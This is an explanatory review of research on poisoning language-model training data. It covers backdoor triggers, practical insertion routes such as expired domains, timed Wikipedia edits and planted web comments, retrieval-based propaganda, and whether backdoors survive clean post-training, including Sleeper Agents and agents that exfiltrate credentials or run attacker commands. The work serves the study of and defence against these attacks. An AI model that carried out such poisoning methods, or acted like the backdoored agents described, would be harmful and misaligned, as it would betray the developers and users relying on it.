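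Earlier researchers had also found that attacks on instruction data needed few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 attack in which Wan and colleagues used 100 poisoned examples to make T5, an older Google text model, treat a phrase they chose as negative.

Poisoned preference data works less directly. A separate reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An attacker who submits false comparisons can teach the reward model to favour harmful answers to any request containing the trigger. Rando and Tramèr (2023) and Fu and colleagues (2024) showed that such attacks are feasible. But according to Souly and colleagues, none of the earlier post-training studies tested how success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data, and many report the amount of poison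 only as a percentage. So there is no count for preference data to compare with the 250 documents. The number needed could well be higher, since the poison has to affect the reward model's training first, and then the language model's.

### How far "near-constant" reaches

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Souly and colleagues' largest model is much smaller than the leading models, and that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data or reading a system's memory. The result makes poisoning the data pipeline more plausible, but it doesn't prove that 250 documents could plant a complicated policy for stealing data in a leading model. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison.

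There is some evidence that they do. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to take a hidden harmful action as an agent. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share, but no run with fewer than 750 of them succeeded.

A complicated trigger also raises the number of poisoned documents needed. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers that work only if several strings all appear in the input, varying the number of strings from one to ten. With nine strings, some training runs hadn't learned the rule well enough after 10,000 examples, and with ten, most hadn't. A trigger like this would, however, be harder to set off by accident.

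The claim that the amount of clean data hardly affects the number of poisoned examples needed has held up in several settings. The separate claim that this number is about 250 applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

### Why clean data might dilute a backdoor so little

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation. They ask how strong a trigger has to be when the attacker poisons a fraction π of one class. In their model, the data form two clouds of points, one for each class, with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. The attacker moves some points of the first class by a distance α in a direction v, which is the trigger, and gives them the label of the second class. The classifier is a single artificial neuron:

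f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The sign of f(x) decides the class. The linear part, w·x, resembles the simple classifier with the white square. The squared part lets the neuron respond to a feature of the data given by the direction u.

Suppose first that the neuron has only its linear part. The poison shifts w against the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to πα. Adding the trigger moves an input by α in that direction, so the input's score changes by about πα · α = πα². For the attack to stay equally effective as π falls, α has to grow as π^(−1/2).

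If the neuron can also learn the feature, u lines up with the trigger and the poison gives β a size proportional to πα². For an input with the trigger, (u·x)² is about α², so the score changes by roughly πα² · α² = πα⁴. To keep this change the same size as π shrinks, α only has to grow as π^(−1/4). With 10,000 times less poison, the attacker needs a trigger 100 times as strong against the linear neuron but only 10 times as strong against the one that learns features. In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs changes in proportion to π², so it barely changes when π is small.

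Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the near-constant count, but it matches that result only loosely. At the standard 20 tokens per parameter, Souly and colleagues' largest model trained on about 22 times as much text as their smallest. Under the theory, with the same number of poisoned documents, the trigger would need to be about 2.2 times as strong, compared with 4.7 times for the linear neuron, so the effect of dilution is smaller but doesn't disappear. Souly and colleagues' trigger phrase may have been much stronger than necessary at every model size, though it isn't clear how to measure the strength of a phrase.

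The evidence for the theory also comes from settings very different from language models. Seddik and Seddik tested it on simulated data and on data modelled on small image collections, with poisoning rates between 1% and 36%. They assume an ideal choice of u and unlimited training data, so their equations include the fraction of poisoned examples but not their number.

### When the percentage does matter

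An attacker may want to make a model worse in general, without a trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how this kind of damage grows with the poisoning rate, ε. They measured it as

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model) / (perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1

with both perplexities taken on clean text. They pretrained language models at several sizes and poisoning rates and found that Δ was roughly proportional to ε^a. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

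This needs explaining, because the simplest theory gives an exponent of 2. A model trained on clean data is near the lowest point of its loss. If everything varies smoothly, a little poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε. The loss there rises with the square of the distance, so the damage should be proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that under these conditions the exponent must be a whole number and is normally 2.

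They then build a model in which it isn't, a linear regression with P parameters and D examples. Each example carries information about only one parameter, chosen at random. The probability that a clean example is larger than t is t^(−q), so a few are enormous and contain much of the useful information. The learner caps the influence of any single example at a level τ. Lowering τ reduces the poison's influence but also discards information from the large clean examples. Halder and colleagues assume that τ takes the best value for each poisoning rate.

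The exponent then depends on how much data there is for each parameter:

- **Little data per parameter.** If P/D stays fixed while ε shrinks, each parameter has only a few examples. Most parameters get no poison. A fraction proportional to ε get a poisoned example that the clean ones can't outweigh, and each of these has a squared error of about τ². Leaving out constants, the total damage is τ^(−q) + ετ². The best τ makes the two terms about equal, and the damage is then proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).
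- **Plenty of data per parameter.** Every parameter gets some poison, but the clean examples dilute its effect to about ετ. The damage is roughly (τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)², and with the best τ it is proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

For q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1. If the poisoning rate falls by a factor of 100, the damage falls by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. The smooth theory would give a factor of 10,000. Simulations of the regression matched both exponents.

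The connection to real language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues suggest that the length of training corresponds to the cutoff τ. Longer training reaches combinations of parameters that the clean data determine only weakly, where a little poison can have a large effect. Under further assumptions, they predict that the exponent starts near 1 and, as training continues, rises to between 1 and 2 in larger models but falls towards 0 in smaller ones. They say these assumptions still have to be established.

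None of this contradicts the 250-document result. Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoors, and they used higher poisoning rates than researchers who study targeted attacks. But their results suggest that the near-constant count is specific to backdoors, because without a trigger the poison has to compete with the clean data.

### Medical misinformation without a trigger

Alber, Yang and colleagues studied a more targeted harm that also needs no trigger. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of their *Nature Medicine* study, describes a simulated attack that planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. The dataset was the Pile, a large public text collection, and the researchers targeted three medical fields, including general medicine and neurosurgery, according to TechSpot.

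NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where part of the team works, reports that the risk of medical harm rose significantly when misinformation made up as little as 0.001% of the training data. A patient or doctor could get a harmful answer to an ordinary question that contains no special phrase. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% is 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

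That comparison is rough, because the medical result is a percentage and doesn't show how the number of documents would change in a larger corpus. False statements about a treatment compete with true ones about it, much as the planted values competed with the honest ones in the averaging example. The attacker's share of the text on that subject therefore probably matters more than their share of the whole corpus. If so, a rarely discussed drug would be an easier target than a widely discussed one, and adding a lot of text about other subjects might not give much protection.

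NYU Langone reports that the most popular open benchmarks for medical models could not identify the poisoned ones. The researchers built a program that checks a model's answers against a database of known medical relationships. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though this figure alone doesn't measure how often it would flag a correct answer.

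## Can an outsider get poisoned data into a real training set?

In the experiments described so far, the researchers controlled the training data and added the poison themselves. An outsider has to publish something and hope that a developer collects it. A web page can be left out at several points before it reaches a model.

### From a web page to a training batch

Developers usually start from a crawl, a collection of web pages that a program downloads by following links. Several large open datasets come from Common Crawl, a public archive. Planted text can fail to get into the crawl. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined eight websites that, according to Reddit users, served generated text to crawlers. Common Crawl had stored such text from only three. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one sent only rate-limit messages, and one assembled its text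 in the visitor's browser, so the stored pages didn't contain it.

Next, software extracts the main text and discards menus, footers and other clutter. It also discards any planted passage that it misclassifies as clutter.

The developer then filters the pages. Typical filters drop pages that come from blocked sites, are in the wrong language, or break simple rules about length, repetition or symbols. Some developers also use a classifier trained to recognise good writing. Most of these filters check a page's form. Zhang and colleagues ran machine-generated nonsense through the filters of FineWeb, a large open dataset, and 91.9% of the pages passed. When the paragraphs didn't end with punctuation, only 16.4% passed.

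If an attacker posts the same document a thousand times, deduplication may leave only one copy in the dataset. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a dataset made from twelve years of Common Crawl, in which removing exact copies reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents all differed from each other, so removing exact copies would not have eliminated them.

Finally, the developer samples from the documents that are left. If the developer trains on a tenth of them, the attacker needs ten times as many poisoned documents to get the same number into the training set.

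Researchers can test only the pipelines that developers publish in enough detail to copy, and other pipelines differ from these. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of crawls from outside suppliers and a selected part of Common Crawl, with separate filters for different kinds of website. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline that also scores each document for factual accuracy, which could catch poison that a check of the document's form alone would miss.

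### Expired domains and timed edits

An attacker can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing a source that developers already use. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gave the first practical demonstration of this, with two attacks.

The first attack, split-view poisoning, works on image datasets that consist of links and captions. Their publishers don't distribute the images, partly for copyright reasons, so each developer downloads them from the original websites. Some of those websites' domain names have since expired, and anyone who buys one can change what later developers download. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, which is about 40,000 images. Another dataset, COYO-700M, took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were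 already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000 in total.

Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains, returned an error message to every image request, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To test the effect on a model, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, of their own copy of LAION-400M and left the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy gave a chosen image the label the attacker wanted in 60% of cases. In a second test, they made an image safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

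The second attack, frontrunning, uses Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on complete copies of the site that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. If a malicious edit is live when the copying program reaches the article, it stays in that copy even after volunteers undo it. The program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, mostly to within about 30 minutes. They combined these predictions with 18 months of edit history and estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits to Wikipedia. The estimate allows only one attempt per article, but it ignores the bans and rate limits that would stop anyone editing on this scale.

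After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the image datasets added checksums, which let a developer detect a changed image. The team also added a checking option to the most popular download tool. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no checksums. Checking them also excludes images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the timing problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to how Wikimedia makes the copies.

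They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack, and found none.

### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) examines poisoning through the rest of the web. The attacker uses software to post comments on many ordinary websites, as propaganda campaigns do to reach human readers.

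Their analysis, HALFLIFE, estimates the probability that a planted text ends up in the finished corpus:

P(included) = P(page can take a comment) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

Each factor applies only to pages that passed the previous step. Graf and colleagues sampled 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive. They replaced real comments in the stored copies with planted questions and answers of about 37 words, then ran the pages through the tools used for Dolma 3.

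| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Language filter (English only) | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Deduplication made no difference. The filters evaluate whole pages, so a comment's survival depends mostly on the page around it. The three filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of the poisoned versions. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds to get past the filters, but this brought no significant improvement.

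They point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But to reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that has comments. The number of attempts needed to insert a fixed number of documents is more informative. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments, so an attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments.

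In practice the number could be much higher. Graf and colleagues posted only on their own test sites, so they couldn't measure how many comments spam filters and moderators would remove. The 3.4% also includes pages where a visitor has to log in. In another count of pages with comments, only 23% let people post without an account. The crawler would also have to visit the page after the attacker posts and before anyone deletes the comment. The survival rates come from one open pipeline, so they may not apply to a commercial developer's.

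Using 250 as the target is also a problem because nobody has shown that 250 comments of 37 words each would plant a backdoor. A comment of that length is about 50 tokens, and Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents were over 30 times as long.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which is especially likely to remove backdoors. When Graf and colleagues tested this, random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and the trigger for a backdoor meant to stop refusals survived in 6.7%. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Comments therefore look like a better route for biased opinions than for backdoors.

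Graf and colleagues poisoned the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to make them favour Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the attacker's company. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time without poison, 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and 71.5% at 0.1%. After instruction tuning on clean examples, the poisoned model differed from a clean one by only 2 to 3 percentage points. With 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a difference that small could be due to chance.

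The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest of these poisoning rates, 0.001%, requires roughly 10,000 surviving comments. At the measured survival rates, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments for that many to survive.

Graf and colleagues also considered advertisements, which would let an attacker pay for space on other people's pages. They found more than a million advertising slots in the crawl, and none contained an advertiser's text. Most were empty placeholders that a browser fills later. Even when they loaded pages in a browser, most adverts appeared in separate frames that text extraction doesn't read.

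### Contributors, users and shared files

Hired contributors can poison post-training data without publishing anything on the web, and so can ordinary users if the developer trains on their ratings. In the studies of such attacks that Zhang and colleagues cite, however, researchers designed the poison themselves. Attackers can also put poisoned code in public repositories, which developers use as training data, and one tool already uploads such code to GitHub automatically.

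Developers also reuse each other's datasets and models. Carlini and colleagues found two image datasets that consist almost entirely of images from a larger one, so poison in the larger dataset could spread to both. They warn that an attacker who compromised a dataset's maintainer could send different files to different users. A developer who uses someone else's model may get a backdoor without collecting any poisoned data, as in Gu and colleagues' scenario of a dishonest trainer.

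### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

Many chatbots search the web before they answer and add what they find to the model's input. The chatbot can then repeat claims from a false article even if the model never trained on it. This is different from data poisoning, though news reports often confuse the two. The model's parameters don't change, and the effect ends when the search stops returning the article.

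The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of websites republishing pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated them in 33.55% of answers and debunked them in 48.22%, according to infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributes this to training data, but the NewsGuard statement quoted in the article is about "the retrieved data of artificial intelligence chatbots".

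A later peer-reviewed audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating them in two countries, and 21 of the 416 answers supported the false claims. That rate, about 5%, is less than a sixth of NewsGuard's. They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as false. In their own audit, 34 answers cited Pravda sites, almost all to questions about obscure details that reliable outlets hadn't covered. They conclude that chatbots cite these sites when a search finds nothing better. This explains the citations convincingly, but the audit can't show whether Pravda articles also influenced the models through training, because citations are only evidence about what the chatbots retrieved.

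More recent tests have the same limitation. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*, the German broadcaster NDR counted over 800,000 articles on the network's German site in three years, but chatbots cited the network in only 2 of 30 queries. The British think tank Demos tested models from five developers on stories from a different Russian source, which is under EU and US sanctions. Jauns.lv's *Krievija mērķtiecīgi “indē” mākslīgo intelektu* reports that 16.6% of the answers used the source in a way that could serve the propaganda, and 52% rejected the claims. Demos calls this poisoning of retrieval.

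Other cases are so far only attempts. The Slovenian newspaper Delo, in *Zavajajoče besede robotskih sogovornikov*, describes a website for a nonexistent "Hanover Institute" with about 150 unsigned articles on Israel and the Palestinians. Delo reports, citing Politico and filings with the US Justice Department, that an advertising agency's subcontractor was behind the site and that it was not meant for human readers. This is evidence of the makers' intent, but it doesn't show that the site affected any model.

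The best evidence that propaganda changes models through training comes from ordinary state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines a search of open training data with pretraining experiments and tests of commercial models. State-scripted news was 41 times as common as Chinese-language Wikipedia in a major open dataset, according to the Princeton public affairs school where one of the researchers works (Princeton SPIA, 2026). Commercial models also gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. This difference could also have causes other than training, but the pretraining experiments can isolate training's effect.

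Governments mostly produce this material for human readers, and one of the researchers notes that its influence on models can be unintentional. Influencing a model this way also takes far more text than a typical poisoning attack. State media may be hard to avoid in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that it makes up as much as 17.8% of Uyghur web data. Some developers now screen their data for it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language data, citing the Pravda network under its earlier name, Portal Kombat.

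### Tools that artists and website owners use

Some people poison data to protest against AI companies or to stop those companies from using their work. Nightshade, a tool for artists, subtly alters an image so that a model that trains on it learns the wrong thing. Its developers showed that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt the output of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL for a particular prompt. People downloaded the tool 250,000 times in five days. Zhang and colleagues cite later work in which such protections weakened when the trainer adapted to them or upscaled the images. The altered images can corrupt models in experiments, but we can't tell from the download count how many ended up in a developer's dataset, or whether they had any effect there.

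Zhang and colleagues traced the output of Poison Fountain, a service that gives crawlers plausible but faulty text and code, and of Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain and 495 from Nepenthes. The researchers also searched two 2025 crawls in FineWeb and found one Nepenthes page, so such material has reached a finished training dataset at least once.

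Poison Fountain's code could probably get further towards a training set if someone uploaded it to public repositories. Zhang and colleagues found errors in 66.5% of the code samples they checked by hand, yet 93.6% of its code passed the filters of StarCoder2, an open code model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of its text passed, depending on the pipeline. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this material, so its effect on a model's behaviour is unknown.

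## Do poisoned behaviours survive later training on clean data?

After a model trains on a poisoned document, the developer continues training it on clean text and then post-trains it. If these later stages removed most backdoors, poisoned pretraining data would do little harm. Souly and colleagues measured their 250-document backdoor only during pretraining, so their result doesn't show whether it would survive later training.

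### Why clean training might or might not erase a backdoor

Training on clean data would never weaken the backdoor in the simple classifier with the white-square trigger. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the pixel it multiplies, and the nine pixels in the trigger's corner are zero in clean images, so the gradients for their weights are also zero.

Training a poisoned language model on clean data can damage the backdoor as a side effect, because the parameters that produce the backdoor also handle ordinary text. Networks often lose an old skill in this way while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

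Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, work out what a single clean training step does, with the same approximation that underlies gradient matching. Let L_bd be the attacker's loss for the backdoor, g_bd its gradient, and g_clean the gradient of the loss on clean data. For a clean step of size η,

L_bd after the step ≈ L_bd before the step − η (g_bd · g_clean)

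Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions and weakens it if they point in opposing directions, even though the trigger never appears in the clean data. In the three backdoored coding models that Zhan and colleagues tested, the product was negative, so clean training worked against the backdoor.

The backdoor's initial strength also affects whether it survives. Zhan and colleagues made variants of one model with roughly the same gradient alignment but backdoors of different strengths. After identical clean training, the attack success rate was 23% for the variants whose backdoors started weakest and up to 95% for those whose backdoors started strongest. But the formula describes only one small step, and both gradients change over thousands of steps, so it can't predict the final result.

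The content of the clean data probably matters as well. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which contradicts a backdoor that makes it comply when those requests include a trigger. Ordinary post-training data contains nothing that contradicts a backdoor for producing gibberish as directly, so gibberish backdoors probably last longer than those that switch off refusals.

### Pretraining poison and "Sleeper Agents"

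The first test of whether pretraining poison survives post-training fits this expectation. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of helpful and safe answers and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

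They tried four attacks, each on separate models:

- **Gibberish.** After post-training, the poisoned models still produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger.
- **Repeating the prompt.** This backdoor could reveal a company's confidential instructions to its chatbot. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written extraction attack.
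- **Biased beliefs.** This attack has no trigger. The models kept a consistent bias towards the product or false fact that the poison favoured.
- **Switching off refusals.** The poisoned models were not measurably less safe than clean ones.

The trigger in the last attack still often made the models produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. The attack's failure is therefore only limited evidence that safety training erases this kind of backdoor.

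*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published earlier in 2024, had reported a more worrying result. They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors, including one that made it insert security flaws into code. The backdoors survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the developer looks for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains against them. Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors persisted best in larger models and in models trained to reason in hidden text before answering.

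But Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors by fine-tuning an already pretrained model on large amounts of malicious data, as Zhang and colleagues point out. An attacker who can only publish web pages couldn't do that. The experiment is better evidence about a developer who receives a model from a dishonest supplier, as in the early work on image classifiers.

### More clean pretraining

Souly and colleagues tested whether their English-to-German backdoor in Pythia survives further pretraining on clean data. They poisoned the model until the attack almost always worked, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, and how fast depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. They compared only three mixtures, so they draw no conclusion about which makes the backdoor last longest.

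In another run, they inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's original training schedule, then finished the schedule on clean data. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, going from 100 to 1,000 steps lowers attack success about as much as going from 10 to 100.

The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set it off. This soon stopped, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. This may help an attacker, because a backdoor that rarely goes off by accident is harder to notice.

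Training that directly contradicted the behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and attack success dropped almost to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut attack success to below 30%. These examples taught the models not to answer in German, but a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against.

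### Clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

More recent experiments separate the stages of post-training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to plant a backdoor that switches off refusals in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning about 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made the attack succeed over 90% of the time. Preference training on clean data then reduced the success rate to near zero at every model size, whether it used DPO or a reward model.

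Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor but doesn't eliminate it. When they also poisoned 5% of the comparisons used to train the reward model, the backdoor worked again, although the same 5% had little effect on a model fine-tuned on clean data. But those poisoned comparisons were part of the preference training, so they may have kept the backdoor from being erased. Poisoning a model after clean preference training would be a better test of whether a dormant backdoor remains.

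Zhan and colleagues studied agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line. They fine-tuned three coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, to send a file of credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. All three did so in 100% of tests. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean data, the rates fell to 8%, 20% and 7%.

They then trained the agents with reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software bugs. The rates barely changed, ending at 7%, 20% and 8%. The reward depended only on clean tasks, so the training was unlikely to change how the agents responded to the trigger. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so this increase could be due to chance.

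Later training can also change a backdoor without removing it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, gave an 8-billion-parameter agent one backdoor and then fine-tuned it to learn another. In 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived fully or partly, and in some cases the old trigger set off the new action. The new data contained its own trigger, so this was not ordinary clean training, but the results show that a model can still recognise a trigger after losing the action that went with it.

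### From a poisoned corpus to a working agent

In the agent experiments above, the attacker tampered with a model after pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining text alone could make a finished agent take a harmful action. They used Alibaba's open Qwen3 design to train models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison.

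The models then went through three clean post-training stages. The first was fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples, about half of them general and half on command-line work, plus safety examples. The second was DPO on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and the third was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The attacker wanted the agent to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server, so Hu and colleagues checked the agents' output for this command.

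The study compared two triggers. One was a rare string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary string, a file path containing a particular company's name, which an employee of that company might well type without the attacker's help.

They also compared two kinds of poison text. Demonstrations were made-up chat transcripts in which an assistant answered the trigger with the harmful command. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact.

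Hu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of about 1,000 test requests per trigger. Their headline figure counts a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of the 32 responses contains the command. They argue that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The single-attempt rate, the share of all responses that contain the command, better reflects the risk in any one interaction. The table gives both rates for declarations at a 0.1% poisoning rate, after all three clean stages. Each is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

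| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
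| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

The largest model must be responding to the rare string fairly often on some requests and hardly ever on most others. If every attempt with the string had the same 1.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would be 1 − 0.982³², or about 44%, but the measured figure is 10.5%.

The clean stages did little to remove the backdoor once it had appeared. For the ordinary string in the largest model, the 32-attempt rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning it was 30.2%, because the model hadn't learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Clean fine-tuning therefore made the backdoor usable. It may also have weakened the backdoor, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' agents, but there is no earlier peak to compare with.

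Demonstrations were much less effective than declarations. In the largest model, their 32-attempt rates were 3.2% for the ordinary string and 0.0% for the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of responding in chats, which clean chats can overwrite, while a declaration teaches a supposed fact that clean chats never correct. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but it fits the idea that a backdoor lasts when the clean data doesn't contradict it.

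Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command. The poisoned models learned a general pattern for the ordinary string, since paths that had never appeared in the poison worked as well as those that had. It is less clear how much of the gap between the triggers is due to the triggers themselves. Hu and colleagues tested the ordinary string with requests to set something up, where downloading a program is a natural step. They tested the rare string with unrelated tasks, from which they had deliberately excluded downloads and installations. They report no test of the same setup requests with another company's path, so the type of request may account for part of the 92.7%.

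### How much poison the agent backdoor needed

A poisoning rate of 0.1% amounts to 100 million tokens, or about half a million documents of 200 tokens each. Zhang and colleagues considered this rate practical because an attacker could make timed edits to Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of their training data. That argument doesn't hold for a corpus such as Dolma 3, where all of Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the documents.

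Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates with the rare string in the largest model, with one training run for each rate:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | At least one success in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The lowest rate amounts to 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues used a similar amount of text, 420,000 tokens in 250 longer documents, and their backdoor reliably produced gibberish before post-training. Here the backdoor succeeded on about 14 of 1,000 requests. The same requests without the trigger produced no successes, so the effect is probably real, but it is very weak.

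The attack failed in all five runs that used only 250 of these short documents, and those runs covered both triggers. Hu and colleagues didn't test the ordinary string in the largest model at any level between 250 documents and the full 0.1%, so their most successful attack could need any amount of poison in that range.

### Larger models

Hu and colleagues expect models much larger than theirs to be at least as vulnerable, because with declarations, attack success rose with model size for both triggers. For the ordinary string, attack success was higher in every run of the largest model than in any run of the two smaller ones. But the largest model was less than seven times the size of the smallest, and all three trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The smallest therefore had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of size from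 that of training far beyond the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

One of their extra runs also goes against the trend. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 40 billion tokens had a 32-attempt rate of 20.8% for the rare string. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens had a rate of only 0.8%. The larger corpus might explain some of the difference, but single runs vary so much that neither figure is reliable.

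Other studies give mixed results on whether backdoors persist more in larger models. *Sleeper Agents* found that they did, but Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter agent kept less of its backdoor after clean fine-tuning than their 7-billion-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues found that persistence clearly increased with size only for the attack that repeats the prompt.

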